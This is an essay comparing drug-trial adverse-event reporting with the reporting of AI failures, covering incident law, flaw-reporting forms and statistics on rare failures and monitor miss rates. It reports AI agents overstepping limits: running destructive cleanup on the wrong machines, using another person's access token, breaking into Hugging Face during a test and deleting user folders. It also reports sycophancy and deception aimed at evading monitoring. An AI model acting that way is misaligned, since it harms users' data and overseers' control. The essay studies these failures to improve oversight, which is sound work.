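Many medical trials produce both a journal article and a much longer clinical study report, which the manufacturer prepares for regulators, so researchers can measure how many harms the articles leave out. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) covers 28 studies that compared published with unpublished sources. When the two sources described the same trials, a median of 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. In the 11 studies that compared the number of adverse events, someone relying on the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%.

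Golder and colleagues found 20 meta-analyses that had estimated a harm with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made 15 of the estimates more precise but usually did not markedly change the direction or statistical significance of the result. This weakens the claim that unreported harms routinely mislead people about known risks. It is weaker evidence about unexpected harms, because a meta-analysis can only estimate a harm that somebody has already chosen to study. Golder and colleagues also warn that researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when it shows a large difference.

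Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche (2016), in *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers*, compared the clinical study reports (8,716 pages) on seven trials of the slimming pill orlistat with the seven journal articles. For four trials, the articles included between 3% and 33% of the recorded adverse events, depending on the trial and the treatment group. The other three articles gave too little information to calculate the share.

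Most of the loss came from filters that Schroll and colleagues did not find in the protocols. Two articles left out events that the investigator considered unrelated to the drug and events with a frequency below 3% or 5%. Another included only gut problems that were possibly or probably related to treatment and twice as common on orlistat as on placebo. Six of the seven articles stated that "all adverse events were recorded", which may well have been true, but recorded events could still be left out of the articles.

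The filters removed most of the adverse events on either treatment. They did not single out the drug's harms, since in each of the four trials the article included a larger share of the events on orlistat than of those on placebo. For one trial, Schroll and colleagues counted every event listed in an appendix and found 3,446, whereas the company's summary had 2,128 because it counted repeated events in the same person once. By their calculation, participants on orlistat had an average of 288 days with adverse events, compared with 141 on placebo. Neither the company's report nor the article mentioned this difference. The study covers one drug from the 1990s, when journals had less room for supplementary data.

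Whether an omission counts as serious can depend on who grades the events. *Reporting of harms outcomes*, a second comparison of orlistat documents, found four trials in which the article included 11% or fewer of the types of serious adverse event. The events missing from the articles were graded mild and unrelated to treatment, so the omissions look less alarming. In a fifth trial, however, the events found only in the company's report included a convulsion and a case of suicidal ideation, both in people taking orlistat.

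A selection rule can keep most harms out of a report without anyone removing a particular harm. In *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials*, Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues (2019) took the rules from reports on gabapentin and on quetiapine, a psychiatric drug, and applied them to the full data. One quetiapine trial had recorded 316 types of adverse event. A rule that included anything affecting at least 1% of any group would have kept 126. The rule in the trial's public reports kept only five, because it required an event to affect at least 10% of patients on quetiapine and to be twice as common as on placebo.

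Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that any trial had set its rule in advance, and they argue that doing so would not be enough. A pre-specified threshold stops authors from choosing which harms to report based on the results, but it still leaves the rarer harms out of every trial's report, so a later review cannot add up the few cases in each. This is the strongest reply to the view that a good plan is sufficient, because authors could follow their plan exactly and readers would still never learn of most of the harms. A related study by Mayo-Wilson, *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately Part 2*, reported that no public source contained all the serious adverse events found in non-public sources on the same trial.

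For gabapentin, the lost information affected what readers could conclude. Mayo-Wilson, Qureshi and colleagues reanalysed individual participants' records from trials that enrolled people between 1996 and 2003 (*Harms were detected but not reported in six clinical trials of gabapentin*, 2023). They found evidence of important harms that were missing from both the published trial reports and systematic reviews. Harms to the nervous system were more common than earlier reports suggested, and the journal articles had overstated the uncertainty about harms.

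Part of that result came from grouping related events, which gave a clearer signal than dozens of separate symptoms. But grouping can also make a harm look less severe, and Junqueira and colleagues give the example of combining migraine with headache. Splitting can obscure harms too. In the orlistat trials, the company avoided the word "diarrhoea" and divided those complaints among categories such as "liquid stools" and "soft stools". An AI team has the same freedom when it decides whether to count a deleted folder as its own category or as one of many "unrequested file changes", so it should publish the individual cases along with the categories.

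### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers rarely publish two records that outsiders can compare, but OpenAI has described one case in which it set aside a warning from outside its evaluation plan. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

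In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its planned measures. It looked good in offline evaluations, and the small share of users who tested it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, but some expert testers who had tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the positive measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

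By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The only sign of the problem was a vague complaint that did not mention it. OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, since people there had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no release test for it.

This case supports counting unplanned findings in the release decision, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI wrote about this release because it went wrong. Testers may have had similar concerns about other releases that turned out fine, and without a record of those concerns, nobody can tell how often they predict a problem. A developer that logged every concern before release, with the number of testers and what they had tried, would eventually find out.

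OpenAI's remedy resembles a hybrid approach. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and be prepared to block a release over qualitative signals even when the measurements looked good.

### Unplanned observations in two system cards

The system cards that developers publish with new models now describe some behaviour that no test was designed to find. Developers have no shared way of labelling such behaviour.

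In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI rates misbehaviour from its internal use by severity. It rates the case in which the model ran destructive cleanup on the wrong virtual machines as level 3, which is partly defined by what a reasonable user would not anticipate. This wording specifies whose expectations matter, so it avoids some of the ambiguity that Junqueira and colleagues see in "unanticipated". But readers still can't tell from a severity level whether OpenAI had named that kind of failure before it started looking. OpenAI is clearer about the replayed conversations, which it described as a search for new classes of misbehaviour.

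Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, labels such behaviour by type and by where it came up. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes overly agentic behaviour that came up when company staff tried out the model. In one example, the model could not open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) because it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it found and used someone else's access token.

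Mentioning internal pilot use partly answers item 6c, because readers learn how the behaviour was found and won't mistake it for a benchmark result. A full answer would also cover how staff reported problems, how many sessions they ran and how Anthropic chose its examples. In OpenAI's case, the equivalent would be a "planned" or "unplanned" label beside the severity level, and neither addition would require a new test.

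### Long lists and chance findings

Someone who reads 400 transcripts closely will find many odd things, most of them harmless. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, warn that reviewers who ask a broad question about harms can be swamped by varied data that make it hard to draw any meaningful conclusion. They also point out that some cases in spontaneous reporting systems are bound to be spurious, and that listing potentially false harms does not make a review more useful.

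Statistical tests make the problem worse. If quetiapine had no effect on any of the 316 types of event in the trial described above, testing each type at the usual 5% level could still produce about 16 significant differences (316 × 0.05). The real number would be lower, since very rare events can hardly reach significance, but a critic could still pick out a few alarming ones. Junqueira and colleagues meet this objection by limiting how authors use the list. They consider p-values of little relevance for harms that nobody assessed systematically, and they urge caution even with simple comparisons between groups. Authors can publish the counts without claiming that any difference is more than chance.

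A supplement with thousands of entries meets the rule on disclosure, but few people will read it, and a developer could bury a serious failure there. Reporting every harm therefore depends on a good summary, and whoever writes it has to choose which harms to include. Loke and colleagues suggest deciding how to classify harms at the protocol stage, so that reviewers do not set their priorities only after seeing the list. A team testing agents could sort its findings by whether the agent destroyed data, exposed data or misled the user, and summarise every case that could not be undone.

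AI evaluations can also produce false entries, because the test itself may have caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in half the tasks of an airline benchmark, and a raw list of failures from that benchmark would have included the testers' mistakes as agent failures. But a developer has a motive to blame the test too often, and that judgement can remove failures from a report much as the judgement "unrelated to the drug" removed so many events from the orlistat articles. The trial rule works well here too. The team can keep the event in the list, state that it thinks the test was at fault, and publish the transcript so that others can disagree.

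### How far a hybrid plan settles the dispute

A hybrid plan gives the defenders of planned results most of what they want. It defines the named harms and fixes how they are counted, so a developer cannot redefine "lost file" after seeing how many files were lost. Other findings are labeled so that no one can present them as tests. People who want every harm reported also gain, because the team must collect and publish failures that it did not name.

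The two sides still disagree about how an unplanned finding should affect a conclusion, and the answer depends on what the conclusion claims. The defenders of planned results are right about comparisons, because one confirmed deletion cannot show that the new agent deletes more folders than the old one. But it does show that the agent can delete a folder nobody asked it to touch. If the report concludes that users can safely give the agent access to their files, the deletion counts against that conclusion whether or not the plan covered it. The team would have to qualify the conclusion or explain why the deletion does not matter.

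Someone still has to choose the named harms. *Harms in Systematic Reviews Paper 3* found that the 70 gabapentin reviews had assessed 97 specific harms, 55 of which appeared in only one review. The reviews had different purposes, so some variation is reasonable, but a developer with this much freedom could name two harms that its model rarely causes and leave the rest to the appendix. Cochrane's requirement to choose outcomes that matter to users helps, and letting outsiders propose some of the named harms would too.

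The value of a hybrid plan also depends on how well the team searches for unplanned harms. A team can promise "We will report any other harms we find" and keep that promise without reading any transcripts. To make the promise checkable, the plan should state how many transcripts people will read and how they will choose them, and the report should state how many they did read. The report should also include serious unplanned harms in its summary, since many readers will read only that.

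With those additions, a hybrid plan is better than either rule alone for deciding what goes into a report, but it doesn't get the report out any sooner. A team could follow its plan perfectly and still take three months to report the deletion, while other people keep running the same agent on their own files.

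## The case for treating an unplanned failure as an incident

Other people who run the coding agent on their own files can back them up, move the agent into a sandbox or stop using it, provided they hear about the deleted folder in time. The warning is just as useful to them if the team's protocol never mentioned deleted files.

A warning also needs much less evidence than a conclusion about how often the agent deletes things. Suppose a backup takes ten minutes and a user who lost the files would have to redo 40 hours of work. The backup is worth making if the chance of a loss is more than 1 in 240 (10 minutes divided by 2,400). One deletion can't show that the chance is that high, but it gives a careful user reason to suspect it might be. A more disruptive precaution, such as withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses depend on, needs stronger evidence.

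Responding quickly to a failure matters more for AI than for many other products because so many people run the same model. A model that wrongly deletes folders can do so on thousands of machines in a week, while a careless programmer endangers only the projects he works on.

This position is compatible with the other two, because the team can warn people today and still wait for a planned test before claiming that the agent deletes more folders than its predecessor.

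### How drug regulators handle a single case

Drug companies have had a detailed rule for urgent warnings since the 1990s. It is guideline E2A of the ICH, a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) contains the full text, and the European regulator, the EMA, still lists the guideline as current in *ICH E2A Clinical safety data management*. E2A applies to drugs that regulators have not yet approved, so most of the cases it covers come from tests.

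A company has to send an expedited report when a reaction is both serious and unexpected, and there is a reasonable suspicion that the drug caused it. A reaction is serious if it

- causes death,
- puts the patient at risk of death at the time,
- requires a hospital stay or prolongs one,
- causes lasting or significant disability, or
- is a birth defect.

Companies should usually count other important medical events as serious too, such as a convulsion that doesn't lead to a hospital stay. A severe event is not necessarily serious. A severe headache, for example, is intense but usually of little medical importance. Failures by a coding agent should likewise be judged by what the user lost. If an agent fills a folder with hundreds of stray files, the failure is severe but not serious, because the user can delete them.

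A reaction is "unexpected" if its nature or severity does not match the current product information, which for an unapproved drug is the Investigator's Brochure, regardless of what a pharmacologist might have predicted. Anyone can check the document, which avoids the problem that Junqueira and colleagues found with the word "unanticipated". The definition also doesn't depend on the trial's protocol. A case of liver damage would be unexpected if the brochure did not list it, even if the protocol named liver damage as an outcome.

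A worse or more specific version of a known reaction also counts as unexpected. If the brochure lists hepatitis, the first case of fulminant hepatitis (sudden liver failure) still requires an expedited report, and so do further cases until the drug company updates the brochure. An AI model's closest equivalent to the brochure is its system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 described a test for overwritten changes, but a wiped home directory is a much worse loss, so by E2A's reasoning it would have been unexpected.

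One case is enough because the report does not have to estimate a rate. It is meant to alert regulators, investigators and others to new and important information, and regulators may respond by limiting or suspending a trial. The duty covers cases from any kind of study, "independent of design or purpose", as well as spontaneous reports and cases the company reads about in a journal. Under this rule, it would not matter that the researcher opened the transcript only to see how long the run took.

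The company has two deadlines, both in calendar days:

- For a fatal or life-threatening reaction, it must notify regulators within 7 days of learning that the case qualifies, and send as complete a report as possible within another 8.
- For any other serious, unexpected reaction, it must report within 15 days.

The first report needs only an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an identifiable source, and an event that is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug. The company then has to seek the missing details and report them. It is enough for either the doctor or the company to suspect the drug, so the company cannot avoid reporting by disagreeing with the doctor.

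Urgent reports can interfere with a blinded trial, where nobody knows which patients received the drug, because a useful warning has to include whether the affected patient received it. The FDA text sensibly advises the company to reveal the treatment for that patient only and, where possible, to keep the people who will analyse the results blinded. An evaluation team could likewise warn users about the deletion without telling the people who grade the remaining runs.

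When a trial's main outcome is itself death or another serious event, revealing which treatment the patient received each time could ruin the trial. The company may therefore agree with regulators in advance to exempt some events from urgent reporting. The same exemption makes sense for AI tests that try to provoke a failure. If a team runs 1,000 attempts to make a model delete files, it doesn't need to issue a separate warning each time the model deletes them.

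### What the AI laws require

In AI, the legal duties are newer and the categories are less settled. The table compares four of these duties as they stood in December 2026. A frontier model here means one of the general-purpose models that require the most computing power.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally since August 2026, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |
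| EU duty for general-purpose models, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
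| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A safety incident, on a definition close to California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 73*, as consolidated in July 2026, sets out the first duty. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The number of days is only an upper limit, counted from when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

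In medicine, E2A sets the shortest deadline for a death, but Article 73 allows up to ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This may be because a disruption can spread while the authorities wait, though a system that has killed one person can also kill another.

Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first told the authorities. A developer's first instinct after a bad failure is to patch the model, which may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

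The 2026 amendment makes it hard to say whether Article 73 has any effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Without those rules, it is unclear which systems Article 73 could cover. This is an inference from the structure of the law, and a court or regulator could read it differently.

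Even after those dates, many existing systems will fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the amended transition rule, the Act applies to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A general coding agent is also unlikely to be on the list of high-risk uses.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template for consultation in late September. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims. The draft, reproduced in the Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic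 risk, which providers report to the AI Office under a separate duty.

That separate duty matters more for models such as GPT-5.6. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act sets no reporting deadline in days for these models, but the voluntary code of practice does for companies that sign it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, gives a timetable that matches the code's. It includes a five-day deadline, absent from Article 73, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). After the first report, the provider sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

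The Commission began to use its powers in August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a German wiki as a noticeboard, but he did not say when the report had arrived (Infobae, *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

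### Whether a failure seen only in testing counts

None of the four duties would clearly cover the deleted folder. The EU's definition of a serious incident, quoted in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of the law, requires that the malfunction led to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
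- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Deleting a disposable folder in a test causes none of these harms. Wiping a user's home directory might count as harm to property, but whether the harm is serious enough is debatable.

Article 73 also covers only systems on the EU market, so it does not apply to a laboratory test before release. The Act makes an exception for tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial of recruitment software on actual applicants, where serious incidents must be reported.

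For general-purpose models, whether a test failure counts as an incident depends mainly on whether it harmed anyone outside the test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. An evaluation can thus produce a reportable incident if the agents get out and damage someone else's systems. If the same agents had attacked a simulated company, they would have shown the same flaw without causing the harm that the Act's definition of an incident requires.

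California's SB 53 comes closest to distinguishing planned from unplanned findings. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

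A developer therefore has no duty to report deception that occurs during a planned test for it, but may have to report within 15 days if the model evades its monitoring during a bug-repair test. New York's definition is close to California's, so the same distinction will probably apply there, with a deadline of 72 hours. The distinction resembles E2A's exception for trials in which the serious event is the main outcome. It is reasonable because a developer testing for deception already expects it and has presumably prepared for it.

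E2A covers more test findings than any of these laws. Besides single cases, companies should quickly report other information that could change the judgement of a drug's benefits and risks. This includes major findings from animal studies, such as signs that the drug causes cancer, even though no patient has been harmed. A destructive failure in a sandbox is the AI equivalent, because it harms nobody in the test but suggests what could happen to people outside it. The AI laws mostly leave such findings to the developer's judgement.

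### Flaws found by outsiders

The legal duties fall on companies, but users and independent researchers also find failures. In software security, people who find a vulnerability follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and give it time to fix the problem before the details become public. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' software patches.

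In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) point out that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem. They also want organisations to track each finding, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. FLARE-AI takes its broad definition of a flaw from an earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025). Under that definition, someone can report a deletion without first deciding whether it is a security vulnerability.

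For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws or incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found five problems:

- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
- **Unclear scope.** Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three. OpenAI has several channels that may cover the same problem.
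- **Inconsistent questions.** The forms range from 7 fields to 53. Most ask only for the name of the model, whereas developers also need the version and how the reporter reached it, for example through a website or another company's product.
- **Little sharing.** There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models could have the same flaw, so the finder has to contact each company.
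- **Illegal evidence.** If a model generates sexual images of children, even keeping the evidence can be a crime, and few of the systems offer any guidance.

Keeping failures private does more harm in AI than in ordinary software, because one jailbreak can work on models from several companies. A developer that fixes it without telling the others protects only its own users.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to replace many forms with one. A reporter can fill in only the required fields or as many as 30.

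| Part of the form | What the reporter enters |
|---|---|
| Opening questions | Whether harm has already occurred; whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw; whether it involves child sexual abuse material |
| Required core | An identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time |
| Optional details | Session identifiers, steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical checks, who was affected, location, policies the system may have violated, evidence files, and whether the flaw is already public |

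Contact details are optional despite the identifier. Each report falls into one of four types, depending on the answers about harm and bad intent. The team's deleted folder would count as a hazard, and a user's wiped home directory would count as a real-world incident. If the third answer is yes, the form rejects the report and directs the person to the proper authorities.

The form also separates severity for an individual from severity for society. Researchers had pointed out that a problem such as sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions. The severity of the April 2025 GPT-4o update depended on the same distinction.

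Once the report is complete, the reporter can download it and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Sending a report through FLARE-AI does not fulfil a legal duty, because it does not produce submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI makes people report more often or developers fix flaws sooner. They have tried prototypes with security researchers who filed flaws they had already found, which can test how usable the form is but cannot show whether people will choose to report through it.

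Some difficulties in reporting AI failures come from AI itself, and a better form won't remove them. Repeating the same steps often reproduces an ordinary software bug, but a model may delete a folder on one attempt and leave it alone on the next nine. Developers also change hosted models without users noticing, so the version that failed may no longer be available by the time someone reads the report. The date, version and session identifier are therefore worth recording immediately, even if the rest of the report has to wait.

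### Early reports are often wrong

A team that reports within days will sometimes blame the agent for a fault in the test, like the faults Kirgis and colleagues found in the airline benchmark. False alarms harm the developer's reputation, and after several of them, users may ignore a report of a real failure.

Regulators deal with this by accepting reports in stages. E2A's first report needs only a few facts, Article 73 allows an incomplete one, and the code of practice adds updates every four weeks. None of these rules treats the first report as a finding about how often the failure occurs. The AI team could do the same by stating what it saw, on which version, how many times, and what it has not yet checked. Before reporting, it should spend an hour checking the instructions and the folder layout, which would catch many test faults without much delay.

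Staged reporting works better for regulators than for the public, because regulators receive every update, while someone who reads an alarming headline may never see the correction. This is a good reason to send the most doubtful reports to the developer and the regulator first, but a weaker reason to withhold advice as easy to follow as "back up your files".

Volume is another concern, because urgent reports would go unread if every odd transcript produced one. E2A limits urgent reports to reactions that are both serious and unexpected. It discourages them for serious reactions that the brochure already covers, unless those reactions become markedly more common. AI developers could adopt the same filter, but only if their system cards listed known failures specifically enough for someone to tell which failures are new.

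### Publication can help attackers

A published jailbreak can be copied within minutes, but the developer may need weeks to stop it, so there is a strong case for initially keeping flaws like this secret. Storing reports centrally carries a similar risk, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a store of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping the reports centrally, although every recipient still has to protect its own copy.

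The argument applies much less to accidents. Knowing that an agent may wipe a home directory by mistake helps users a great deal and attackers little. FLARE-AI's question about bad intent is a practical way to tell accidents from attacks. Even when the method has to remain secret, a developer can often publish a precaution, such as advising users not to give the agent full access to their machines until further notice.

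California has adopted a compromise, confidential reporting to a regulator. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised summaries once a year. This keeps trade secrets and unfixed flaws out of public view, but a yearly summary arrives too late to prevent the next deletion, so the regulator would have to warn people itself or press the developer to do so.

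Secrecy without an end date also suits a developer that would prefer never to publish. In software security, the finder usually sets a date after which the details become public, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has published or is about to, yet only two of the existing forms, from Google and the coordination centre CERT, include this question. FLARE-AI includes a question about the reporter's timetable, and the answer in its sample report is 1 to 30 days.

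### Reporting duties may discourage looking

Under most of these rules, the deadline starts when the company learns of the problem. A company that reads fewer transcripts will learn of fewer problems and have fewer to report. It might also avoid writing down what it suspects. The incentive is clear, but this is not a measured effect.

Drug companies have the same incentive not to look for problems, but they must run trials before they can sell a new drug. The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU's requirement that providers of models with systemic risk evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A duty to report is much safer when paired with a duty to test, and safer still if the developer must state how many transcripts it read.

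SB 53's exclusion for planned deception tests also helps, because it lets a developer search hard for deception without having to file a report each time it finds some. But excluding all testing would go too far, because other people would lose the early warnings that make testing valuable to them.

Independent testers worry instead that probing a model may break its terms of service or the law, and that their own report would be evidence against them. Longpre and colleagues changed a label on their form from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing. The new wording gives no legal protection, though. Testers need a safe harbour, which is a promise or a law that shields people who search for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. US copyright law has limited exemptions for security research, and Longpre and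 colleagues regard broader protection as essential. Without it, testers who find a failure may decide that it is safest not to report it.

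## What a failure rate means when the failure was not looked for

Readers told that the coding agent deleted a folder will want to know how often it does that. Suppose the team reads the transcripts of all 200 runs in its test and finds no other deletion. The resulting rate of 0.5% is probably too high, because the team would not have calculated it if no deletion had turned up.

### Why a first sighting exaggerates the rate

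Suppose the agent can fail in 50 ways, each independent of the others and each with a true rate of 0.05%, or once in 2,000 runs. Nobody on the team has a list of the 50.

Any particular kind of failure has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs (1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200). Across 50 kinds, the team can expect to see about 4.8 (50 × 0.095) and is almost certain to see at least one.

Each kind of failure the team sees will have an apparent rate of at least one in 200, or 0.5%, because it has appeared at least once. That is ten times its true rate. The other 45 or so kinds will have an apparent rate of zero, which is too low, but the team won't report them because it doesn't know they exist.

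If the team could average over all 50 kinds of failure, the high figures and the zeros would tend to cancel out. The bias comes from picking out the kinds that appeared. A team that decided beforehand to count runs with any failure would avoid this bias, and would expect to find a failure in about 2.5% of runs.

An ordinary confidence interval does not solve the problem. For one failure in 200 runs, the 95% interval is about 0.01% to 2.8%, which happens to include the true rate here. But if the agent could also fail in thousands of other ways that each happen once in a million runs, any of these that turned up in the 200 runs would get an interval starting at about 0.01% or higher, which would always exclude its true rate of 0.0001%.

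Statisticians can correct for this by calculating the probability of exactly one sighting, given that there was at least one. That probability is 95% at a true rate of one in 2,000 and over 99.9% at one in a million, so a single sighting is almost equally compatible with both rates, even though one is 500 times the other. After correction, the data that revealed the failure still give an upper limit of about 2.3% on the rate, but they give almost no information about how low it might be.

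The exaggeration shrinks as the number of sightings grows. In 20,000 runs, each of the 50 kinds would appear about ten times, and hardly any would be missed.

Stopping at the first failure causes a similar bias. If the team runs the agent until it deletes a folder, then divides one by the number of runs, the estimate will average about 0.38% when the true rate is 0.05%, because cases where the first failure comes early pull the average up.

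### Comparisons that nobody counted

Selection can also produce false differences between models. Suppose the team compares a new agent with its predecessor on 20 kinds of failure, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the two agents are really identical, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^K,

where α is the false-alarm rate of each test and K is the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons at 0.05, this comes to 64%. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so the chance is usually lower when failures tend to occur together, as deleting and overwriting files might.

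The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides α by K. Testing each of the 20 differences at 0.0025 reduces the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%.

This correction requires a value for K, which nobody knows for an unplanned failure. A researcher who reads transcripts with an open mind makes many comparisons without recording them, including some she would notice only if the result were striking. The team can instead name one difference and then test it on fresh runs, so that K is 1.

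### Failures that never appeared

If the true rate of a failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the "rule of three". After no failures in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent that deletes a folder in 1% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without deleting one.

The rule only works if somebody checked all 300 runs in a way that would have caught the failure, and if the runs resemble the conditions where people will apply the bound.

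Even a very large test can miss rare failures. OpenAI ran a simulation for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, on more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex. If a particular failure never appeared in 54,000 tasks, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, a failure at that rate would occur about 55 times daily.

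### Repeated attempts and missed cases

In red-teaming, the success rate depends on how many attempts the attackers get. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three percentages for the same model, so the number of attempts has to appear beside the rate.

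A reader who knows the number of attempts can estimate the success rate per attempt. A 50% success rate within 10 attempts implies about 6.7% per attempt, whereas 50% within 100 attempts implies only 0.7%. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But red-teamers learn from failed attempts, which raises their chances over time, and some prompts never work however often anyone repeats them. Publishing the measured success rate after one, 10 and 100 attempts is therefore better than relying on the formula.

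When a team uses a monitor to find failures, it also has to account for the ones the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor that catches 40% of deletions screens 10,000 runs, and the team confirms 12 deletions among the runs it flags. The estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30, so the estimated rate is 0.3% rather than 0.12%.

If nobody checks the flagged runs by hand, the team must correct for false alarms too:

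true rate = (share of runs flagged − f) ÷ (s − f),

where s is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. A monitor that flags 1.2% of runs, catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs gives an estimate of 0.25%. If f were 1.2%, the estimate would be zero. For rare failures, a tiny error in f can thus wipe out the whole result, so it is usually worth having people read the flagged transcripts.

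Known cases can help estimate s. Anthropic scanned old transcripts after discovering that a misconfiguration had connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the open internet. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that scan had flagged. The two stages found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still do so about 5% of the time. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are weaker evidence that the scan would work on tests set up differently.

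### Rare failures at large scale

The table shows how rare failures can escape testing and still happen every day. The last column assumes 10 million runs a day.

| True rate | Chance of appearing in 200 runs | Chance of appearing in 10,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | Nearly 100% | About 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% | About 6,000 | 5,000 |
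| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% | About 300,000 | 100 |
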